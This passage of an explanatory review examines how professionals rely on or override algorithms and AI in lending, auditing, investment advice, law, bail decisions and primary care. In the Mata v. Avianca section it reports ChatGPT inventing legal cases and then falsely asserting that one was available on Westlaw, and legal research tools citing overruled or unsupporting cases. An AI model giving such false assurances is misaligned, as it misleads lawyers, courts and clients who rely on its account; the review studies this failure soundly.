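Algorithms have done well in direct comparisons with human lenders. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic decisions led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human decisions. In a study of a small-business lender, Liu found that a machine-learning model was also much better than loan officers at using the coded information in an application. The main argument for keeping loan officers is that they can learn things that are not in the data.

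Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, tested this with the records of a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI make all its lending decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

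The analysis covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of them. The share of the AI's rejections that officers overruled can't be calculated, because Chinese privacy law prevented the company from keeping records of failed applications. The 60.9% figure is also poor evidence of distrust, because overruling the AI was part of the officers' job, and even an officer who thought highly of it might have done so often. The company had brought officers back partly to reach borrowers for whom personal information mattered more, and a new cap on interest rates had limited the AI's ability to charge risky borrowers more.

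| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term of the credit line | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit (yuan) | 12,109 (estimated) | 13,153 |

By this estimate, the officers' decisions earned about 9% more on average than the AI's would have, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Most of the difference in profit came from the amount lent.

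The comparison favours the officers more than it appears to. To estimate the AI's profit, Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms. For applications that the AI had rejected, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to others at its average interest rate, but they kept the original borrower's repayment record. The AI therefore got no credit for rejecting bad borrowers. Very few borrowers failed to repay their principal, partly because China has no personal bankruptcy and the company pursues debts hard, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives. Lending more tends to look like good judgement in a year with so few losses, but the same officers might have looked reckless in a downturn.

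The differences between loans are more informative, because most of these assumptions apply to all of them. Officers had to write down their reasons, and Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments by topic. They compared the officers' contribution to profit on loans with and without each feature:

| Feature of the loan | Change in officers' contribution (percentage points of the amount lent) |
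|---|---|
| Comments mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.44 |
| Comments discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

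The officers' average contribution was only 0.21 points, so several of these differences are large by comparison. The information that helped was the kind a person gets by asking, such as one officer's note that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Harmful decisions often had little to do with what officers thought of the AI. An officer could overrule an AI she believes is excellent because she is lenient with someone from her hometown or is short of her approval target.

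Chen and colleagues attribute two of the losses to algorithm aversion, those on borrowers with other loans and those that followed requests for information the AI had already used. They argue that an officer who trusted the AI would have deferred to it on complicated debts and would not have asked for the same documents again. This is plausible, but an officer who trusted the AI and misjudged complicated debts would produce the same figures. The link between repeated requests and losses was also no longer statistically significant when the analysis included all the features together.

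One officer said that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." This belief about capability was probably wrong in many cases at this lender. But Chen and colleagues did not survey the officers, so they can't show how many shared it or whether those who did made worse decisions.

In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number. After that, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, while the two signs of aversion were associated with bigger losses. Chen and colleagues think officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on the quality of their decisions. If so, accountability for results can make professionals more careful but also overconfident in their own judgement.

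### When an override helps

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company whose AI scores business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. They randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the credit line the AI recommended for each customer. The other suppliers also saw the recommendations and could depart from them, but had no slider. Departures from the AI's recommendations grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider.

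Suppliers with extra discretion to override the AI ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores, but this improvement came only from private firms with neither public accounts nor social media. For private firms with social media accounts, the extra discretion made no difference, perhaps because the AI could already learn enough about them. Where suppliers competed for a customer, discretion led to worse credit risk but more future sales. Those overrides would look like mistakes if judged only by late payments, but the suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business.

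Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, examined how evaluators choose which recommendations to reject. In their field experiment, people evaluated loan applications with an algorithm. The experiment varied whether they had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said the gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which people corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

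The best clue was a rationale that seemed to contradict itself, such as when an algorithm rejected an applicant but listed mostly points in his favour. Seeing the rationale made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though it did not make them disagree much more often. They wrongly rejected fewer good applicants without approving many more who went on to default. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found something similar at an Asian microloan company, where evaluators made better decisions when they had both plenty of information and explanations from the machine.

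Private information is useful only if people rely less on an algorithm when they know something important that it lacks. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of research in the journal *Management Science*, describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people predicted demand for a product. They tended to take the same weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's whether or not they had important information that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when their information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

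A loan officer who always splits the difference between her own estimate of default risk, 20%, and the algorithm's, 10%, will use 15%. At that figure the expected profit on the loan is $75, so she approves it. That may be reasonable if her 20% is only a hunch. But if the borrower has just told her that he is losing his biggest customer, which isn't in the algorithm's data, she should have kept her own figure and rejected the loan. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them decide when to depart from it. Knowing the inputs gives a lender a narrow belief about the algorithm's capability, which is probably more useful to her than an opinion on how intelligent AI is.

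People also override algorithms that they believe are accurate. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Participants could make either choice without doubting the AI's accuracy.

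### The same evidence from a specialist or an AI

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair. Some of the numbers are estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on bad loans, so audit firms employ specialists who produce their own estimates to compare. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors give these comparison estimates less weight when they come from an AI. The figures below are from an earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*.

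The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average. They read about an imaginary bank that had overstated its earnings by $28 million, according to evidence from their own firm. The evidence was identical, but some read that it came from the firm's specialists and others that it came from its AI system. The bank disagreed with the evidence. Depending on the version, it had valued the property behind its loans using either its staff's judgement or detailed price indices. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment to the bank's figures.

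| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Bank used staff judgement | Bank used price indices |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

These adjustments are much like weights of advice if the bank's own figure is treated as the starting point. When the bank had used price indices, auditors moved 71% of the way to the specialists' figure but only 40% of the way to the AI's. When the bank had used staff judgement, the source made little difference (79% for the specialists and 71% for the AI). Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when it rested on indices, whether their own firm's evidence came from specialists or an AI. But that opinion reduced their adjustments more when their firm's evidence came from an AI.

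A survey might not have revealed this, because auditors in both groups agreed about equally that their firm considered the source credible (5.9 out of 7 for the specialists and 5.6 for the AI). But the question was about the firm's opinion, and the auditors may have privately thought less of the AI.

The finding that the AI's disadvantage depended on the bank's method is fairly fragile. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who had misremembered the source of the evidence or the bank's method, including 12 from the group with the $11.2 million average. With them included, the result was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.16, compared with 0.02). Estimates like these also have no objectively correct answer, so a small adjustment isn't necessarily underreliance. The bank had used only the two most favourable of the three indices that the audit firm had consulted, which hinted that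 it was biased. Only 4% of the auditors had ever worked with AI on an audit, which would be surprising today.

### Protecting one's own competence

Later experiments suggest that some of this resistance comes more from how auditors see themselves than from how they see AI. Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, describes two experiments by Mark Peecher and colleagues with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Just before an audit case, some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about their weakest skill discounted good advice more heavily when a specialist had based it largely on AI.

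They also rated the specialist as less competent and the advice as worse, according to the researchers' account for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), although neither had changed. In the second experiment, auditors who had written about a strength gave the advice more weight than those who had written about their commute, a neutral topic. The researchers concluded that apparent algorithm aversion may be self-protection.

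These results complicate the idea that beliefs about AI determine reliance, because a threat to the auditors' self-image seems to have lowered both their opinion of the advice and their use of it. If talk of human-level AI makes auditors feel that their skills are losing value, some might rely on AI less even as they come to think it more capable. Nobody has tested this directly, but the researchers advise firms to call AI training "skill building" because "upskilling" implies that auditors lack skills.

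A study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, reported by Gies College of Business (2025), found that a firm's description of an algorithm's ability to adapt influences users' trust and reliance. Such a description comes closer to changing beliefs about capability than the writing exercise did, but the study concerns only one feature of one algorithm.

The managers whose accounts are under audit may respond differently. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers considered an auditor's evidence about a patent's value. At companies that used AI, managers accepted a figure nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI than when it came from a person, a difference of about $1 million. Managers at other companies trusted the two sources almost equally. Experience with AI may not explain this result, because companies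 that use AI differ from others in many ways. Still, auditors who play down AI evidence because they expect clients to dismiss it may be misjudging them.

### Advisers, analysts and their clients

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker, who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, so there was no sign that the banker was overriding good recommendations.

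Customers followed the AI's advice more often when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments, and were better off as a result. The *Management Science* overview attributes the effect to the emotional appeal of the banker's involvement, which built trust. A belief that the banker had improved the advice did not seem to be the reason. Because clients' attitudes can limit how professionals use AI, an adviser who thinks the AI is always right may still have to present its advice as partly her own.

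A human adviser isn't always more persuasive than an algorithm. The same overview describes a financial-market experiment by Kormylo and colleagues in which people who risked betrayal by their adviser rejected advice from human experts, and earned 20% less as a result, but did not reject advice from algorithms in the same way. Whether a banker makes AI advice more acceptable may depend on whether clients think she works for them or for the bank.

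There is less evidence on financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares, though Chen and colleagues summarise several studies. Bertomeu and colleagues used Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023 to show that analysts had built LLMs into their work and that using them affected their forecasts. The ban makes a good natural experiment because analysts did not choose when to lose the tool. But its effect on forecasts overall doesn't show whether an analyst accepted the model's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones.

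Sean Cao and colleagues compared human analysts with an AI analyst, then gave the AI the human forecasts as an extra input. The human forecasts added most for companies with volatile earnings, shares that rarely trade, or valuable assets that are hard to measure, such as patents. That resembles the suppliers' advantage with customers who left little public information. However, the weight on the human forecasts in this study was set by the AI model. An analyst who has to weigh the AI's forecast against her own could easily get it wrong, as the radiologists reading chest X-rays did.

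### Selling AI that wasn't there

Financial firms have an incentive to make their AI sound impressive, and regulators have penalized some for making false claims about it. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments, but it did not have that capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

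In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $40 million from investors by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were doing so by hand.

These cases are evidence of where some inflated beliefs about AI come from. They can't show how common such claims are, because regulators catch only some of them, and exaggerations that can't be proved false may never lead to a case. The claims are also about particular products, not about how close AI is to human ability.

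The settlements also don't show that anyone relied on the claims, because the SEC can act against an adviser for a misleading statement without proving that a client acted on it. Some clients may have chosen Delphia for its supposed AI, while others may have ignored the claim or never read it. The experiment with the fake AI mouse found that such claims can raise expectations without changing performance. To test whether the claims affect reliance, a researcher would need to show investors the same recommendation with and without the false claim and compare how much they invest.

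## Lawyers and judges using AI

American courts have caught hundreds of lawyers relying on cases or quotations that an AI had invented, even though a lawyer can usually check in minutes whether a case exists. Judges, by contrast, often go against the risk scores that an older kind of software produces to help them decide whether to release defendants before trial.

### A lawyer who took ChatGPT for a search engine

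*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, has an unusually full record of how a lawyer came to rely on invented cases. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hurt his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

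Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts. His firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, two of the leading legal databases, and the research service it did use gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family but had never used it, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine." He asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for filing a lawsuit, then asked for supporting cases, which it made up.

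This belief was more about what kind of thing ChatGPT was than how intelligent it was. A search engine may return irrelevant cases or miss the best one, but it doesn't invent cases. Schwartz also said the cases had seemed reliable because they had captions, judges from the right places and detailed facts. Those details would be good evidence if they came from a colleague, because a person would find it harder to invent them than to look them up. Schwartz seems to have projected human traits onto ChatGPT, though his testimony alone can't establish that.

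He confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on his firm's research service but couldn't find the full text of another, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get," he recalled thinking. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Carefully reading the text he had might have helped more. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish," and the case changes from a claim over one man's death to a claim by another man who couldn't board an overbooked flight.

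Avianca's lawyers told the court on 15 March that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't either, and in April it ordered the opposing lawyers to provide copies. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the original brief, submitted them. Neither admitted the truth until 25 May. Schwartz claimed that until early May he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could invent several cases. Castel didn't believe him, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, realised that the court couldn't find the cases, and failed to find *Varghese* himself. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

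Overtrust therefore explains the original brief much better than it explains the two months that followed. Even for the brief, the evidence is testimony from a man who faced punishment and had a strong reason to describe an honest mistake. LoDuca's part had little to do with AI. He read the brief for style and checked none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a more recent case in Louisiana that ignorance explains less well. A lawyer used Anthropic's Claude to write a brief, and a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. In Dietvorst's experiments, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it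 err, but this lawyer knew Claude had erred and still relied on it to fix its mistakes. According to the court, he had believed its output was accurate.

### More than 2,000 decisions but no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A hallucination is false material that an AI presents as fact. The database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

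Charlotin lists a case only if a court or tribunal did more than mention AI in passing and concluded, at least by implication, that someone in the case had used hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation usually isn't enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list covers warnings as well as penalties, and people who represented themselves as well as lawyers. Self-represented people account for 885 of the US entries, compared with 587 that involve lawyers. By Vaquill's count, the entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

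To turn such counts into an error rate, one would need to know:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{AI-assisted filings with hallucinated material}}{\text{all AI-assisted filings}}$$

The database undercounts fakes because it leaves out any that nobody noticed or that no court discussed. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of AI-assisted filings, which nobody knows. The 361 entries would be about one in 277 if US lawyers had made 100,000 such filings in 2026, and about one in 13,850 if they had made 5 million.

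Calculating a rate of overreliance would require another denominator, the number of hallucinations that AI gave to lawyers. Courts never find out about the invented cases that lawyers spot and delete, so the same 361 entries could come from many lawyers who catch 99% of the fakes or a few who catch half.

Trends in the count are also hard to interpret. The rise in 2025 could reflect more use of AI, more checking by judges and opponents, or more people sending cases to Charlotin. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating." But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide with AI-generated errors fell in the second and third quarters of the year. Lawyers may have started checking their citations, the tools may have improved, or judges may have stopped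 mentioning every fake citation.

### Invented cases in a judge's order

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named plaintiffs who weren't part of the lawsuit, misquoted the law and cited cases that don't seem to exist, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). Wingate replaced the order three days later, but the new version still cited a 1974 appeal decision that doesn't appear to exist.

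In a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that his staff had published an early draft by mistake. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight." A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them. Printing the cases is an easy way to catch invented citations, because a case that doesn't exist won't be in Westlaw.

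In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit overturned a later order that Wingate had made in the lawsuit and sent the case to another judge, a more serious consequence than a typical lawyer's fine. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the court called his first order a "botch job." According to the law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the court thought an objective observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial.

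Other judges besides Wingate have issued such orders. Bloomberg Law reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued one with invented quotations after a law school intern used ChatGPT for research. Both judges said their staff had used the AI, so asking Wingate and Neals what they thought of it would probably not have predicted either mistake. Like LoDuca, they signed work that other people had prepared. By contrast, a state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research himself, according to Dechert. His order cited two cases that don't exist.

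### Legal research tools

Companies that run legal databases sell AI tools that are supposed to prevent such mistakes. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and an LLM then writes an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations."

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims at Stanford with more than 200 legal questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Those tests are now more than two years old, but lawyers still hear the figures cited as if they described current products. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says in the present tense that RAG tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time.

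The Stanford team counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Many such answers cite real cases. Lexis+ AI, for instance, relied on an abortion decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools gave reasonable-sounding answers but cited cases that didn't support them. Lawyers who learned from *Mata* to check that a case exists would miss these errors unless they also read the case.

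*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether particular states have particular rules on unemployment insurance.

| Test | Tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, over 200 varied questions | Lexis+ AI | 65% |
| | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% |
| 2026, 1,647 yes-or-no questions | Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| | Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% |

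These figures can't show whether the tools improved, because the questions were different and answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50% on the newer test. The two tools also made opposite kinds of mistakes. Half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the rules that existed. A lawyer should therefore be most suspicious when Westlaw reports a rule and when Lexis+ AI reports none, which she could not learn from their overall accuracy of about 60%.

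The comparison may be a little unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background. The official answers, compiled by government lawyers, also had gaps. Correcting them raised the accuracy of STARA, a system that some of the researchers helped develop, from 83% to 92%. But the researchers concentrated on STARA's apparent errors and did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way.

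Courts don't accept a reputable brand as an excuse. In April 2026 a lawyer admitted to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that he had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

### Experiments with law students

Randomised trials have mostly tested whether AI makes legal work better or faster. In 2023 Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had law students complete realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most.

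In a larger trial published in 2025, Schwarcz and other colleagues had students do six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a RAG tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of work overall and made students more productive on most tasks. Students who used o1-preview handed in more hallucinated material, while those who used Vincent AI handed in about as much as students without AI.

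The o1-preview result shows that some students accepted false output, but it doesn't give a rate of overreliance without knowing how much false output they saw and how much they caught. The Vincent AI result is just as ambiguous, because the tool may have invented very little or the students may have checked it well. Qazi's team planted known errors in the AI answers it gave physicians, but neither of these trials did so with students. The students also had no client, opponent or judge to worry about.

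### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Research on judges and risk scores goes back further and measures reliance more directly. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), used in many American courts, is a points system based on nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and a judge could work it out on paper. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. For the first score, one missed court date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four, before conversion to the six-point scale.

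In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues tested whether the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changes decisions. Staff calculated it for every defendant, but the judge saw it only in randomly selected cases. It came with a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a written promise to return, or to require cash bail. Eli Ben-Michael and others on the team later compared the recommendations with the decisions in 1,891 cases.

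| Decision | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail required, whatever the recommendation | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it in about three-quarters of cases, but they would have made the same decision in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so the agreement rate overstates how much they relied on it. Showing them the PSA reduced disagreement from 30.1% to 24.5%, or by just under a fifth. It hardly changed how often defendants had to post cash bail.

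Evidence from Kentucky suggests that risk scores can have limited influence on judges. A 2011 law there required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

### Defendants who stay in jail

To find out whether judges were right to depart from a score, researchers need to know what defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe for those who stay in jail. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants, but the imbalance in which mistakes become visible is particularly strong for judges. A judge's mistake is visible when she releases someone despite a high-risk score and he commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have behaved well.

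Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 defendants. A strict judge releases 80 of them, and 8 are arrested again. Her record doesn't show whether she jailed the 20 most dangerous defendants or whether those 20 were no riskier than the rest, in which case about 2 of them would have been arrested again if released.

One solution is to compare her with a more lenient judge in a court that assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose the lenient judge gets 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom 12 are arrested again. If he releases everyone the strict judge would, plus ten more, then those ten account for the four extra arrests:

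$$\frac{12 - 8}{90 - 80} = 40\%$$

That is four times the 10% rate among the 80 defendants the strict judge released, so she was probably right that those ten were riskier. The comparison gives no information about the ten defendants both judges would jail. It is also invalid if the judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how many to release.

In a 2018 study of New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate that an algorithm could prevent up to 25% of crime by defendants awaiting trial, without jailing more people. The estimate came from a simulation, and real judges would have been free to ignore the algorithm.

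Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events. Similarly, loan officers' overrides helped when they knew something that the AI did not.

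Random assignment is another way to avoid the problem. In Dane County, chance determined whether a judge saw a defendant's PSA, so the two groups of defendants should have been equally risky on average, and a difference in the judges' error rates could be attributed to the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy when judges saw it. They also estimated that following the PSA automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judges made.

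This study and the one by Angelova and colleagues addressed somewhat different questions, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict each other. Angelova's team asked whether an algorithm would choose better than a judge if it released the same number of people. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail considerably more often than judges required it, and unnecessary cash bail counted as an error in the analysis. A score can therefore rank defendants well even when the recommendations that come with it are too harsh.

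### Which differences could beliefs explain?

LLMs and risk scores differ in almost everything that might affect reliance:

| | LLM used for legal research | Pretrial risk score |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A fluent argument with citations | A few numbers and a recommendation |
| What it seems to be | A search engine or a knowledgeable colleague | A form |
| What it saves | Hours of research and writing | Very little, since the judge still holds the hearing |
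| How to check it | Read the cited cases | Wait, if the defendant is released |
| Who notices a mistake | The opponent or the court | Often nobody |

Part of the reason lawyers over-rely on LLMs while judges resist risk scores could be that LLMs seem more intelligent. Schwartz's idea of ChatGPT affected which errors he thought to look for, and a judge who doubts that nine facts can sum up a person has a reason to depart from the PSA. But the court record and the Dane County experiment don't include comparable measures of what lawyers and judges believed, so they can't confirm this explanation.

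Workload could also lead lawyers to leave citations unchecked. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes two and a half hours, which a lawyer values at $500. Among the US lawyer cases in Vaquill's count that have a dollar figure, the median amount is $3,000. In purely financial terms, checking is worthwhile only if she would otherwise have more than a one-in-six chance of having to pay that amount. A lawyer who knew that ChatGPT invents cases could therefore still decide not to check. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. The calculation may help explain this, although it leaves out the lawyer's reputation, her client and her duty to the court.

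Risk scores don't save judges much work, so judges have less to gain by accepting them without thought. Judges also have other reasons to depart from the scores. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation against money bail for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants. A low opinion of risk scores in general would not produce this racial difference.

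When judges in Dane County saw the PSA and departed from it, they were more than twice as likely to be lenient as harsh. Fear of blame can't be the main reason for these departures, because it gives judges a reason to be harsh. The public may blame them for a crime by someone they released but will rarely learn of a defendant they jailed needlessly.

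## Measuring and correcting reliance on systems in use

A hospital or bank that uses AI usually keeps a log of what the software recommended and what the professional then decided. It can use the log to calculate the share of recommendations that professionals rejected (the override rate) and the share they followed (the acceptance rate). Neither rate can reveal automation bias, because the log doesn't record whether the recommendation or the professional's decision was correct.

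### Two clinics with the same override rate

Suppose two clinics use the same AI on 100 cases each. Every case has two possible answers, and the AI is wrong on 10 of them. Each clinic overrides the AI 10 times. The first does so on exactly the 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and gets all 100 right. The second rejects 10 correct recommendations and accepts all 10 wrong ones, so it gets 80 right. If *c* is the number of overrides that correct an error, then:

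$$\text{right answers} = 90 - (10 - c) + c = 80 + 2c$$

Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A clinic that accepted all its advice would get 90 right, while a clinic that overrode it in 10 cases chosen at random would, on average, correct one error, introduce nine and get 82 right. Overrides therefore help only if more than half of them are correct. The second clinic overrides the AI as often as the AI errs, so its override rate would look appropriate even to a manager who knew the AI's accuracy.

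Medication alerts warn prescribers about allergies, interactions or unsuitable doses. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts in outpatient care and found that prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy warnings and advice about patients with poor kidney function almost equally often (77.4% and 78.0%), but the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney ones.

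Those alerts came from fixed rules, and prescribers may treat an LLM differently, but the override rate has the same problem as a measure in both cases. A hospital that tried to lower its rate would have done some good with the kidney advice, but would also have pushed prescribers to obey allergy warnings they were right to ignore.

### Checking decisions against what happened

One remedy is to find out what was wrong with each patient, separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, and count how often clinicians followed it in each group. This requires a reliable outcome for every case, including those with no alert. The decision itself often prevents anyone from observing that outcome, as it does when a lender rejects a borrower or a judge jails a defendant. In medicine the decision can also change the outcome. If software predicts that a patient will deteriorate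 and a nurse acts in time to prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm and the nurse looks too trusting.

Researchers can ask experts to judge the advice instead. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did this at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine. Their record software includes AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a critical concern.

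Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from a trial in 2025. They rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| Clinician's response to the red alert | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

An acceptance rate that counted partial adherence would be 77%, but the physicians considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. At least 484 of these decisions came from clinicians who followed some or all of the advice, because there were only 232 refusals. Bad advice could explain few of the 484, because only 42 pieces of advice were rated unsafe or inappropriate. In most of them, the clinician probably followed part of some good advice and left out something important. On red alerts, underreliance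 was therefore far more common than overreliance.

A review of alerts can't detect omission errors, because these happen when no alert appears. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of the risk. In it, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

| Final signal for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
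|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
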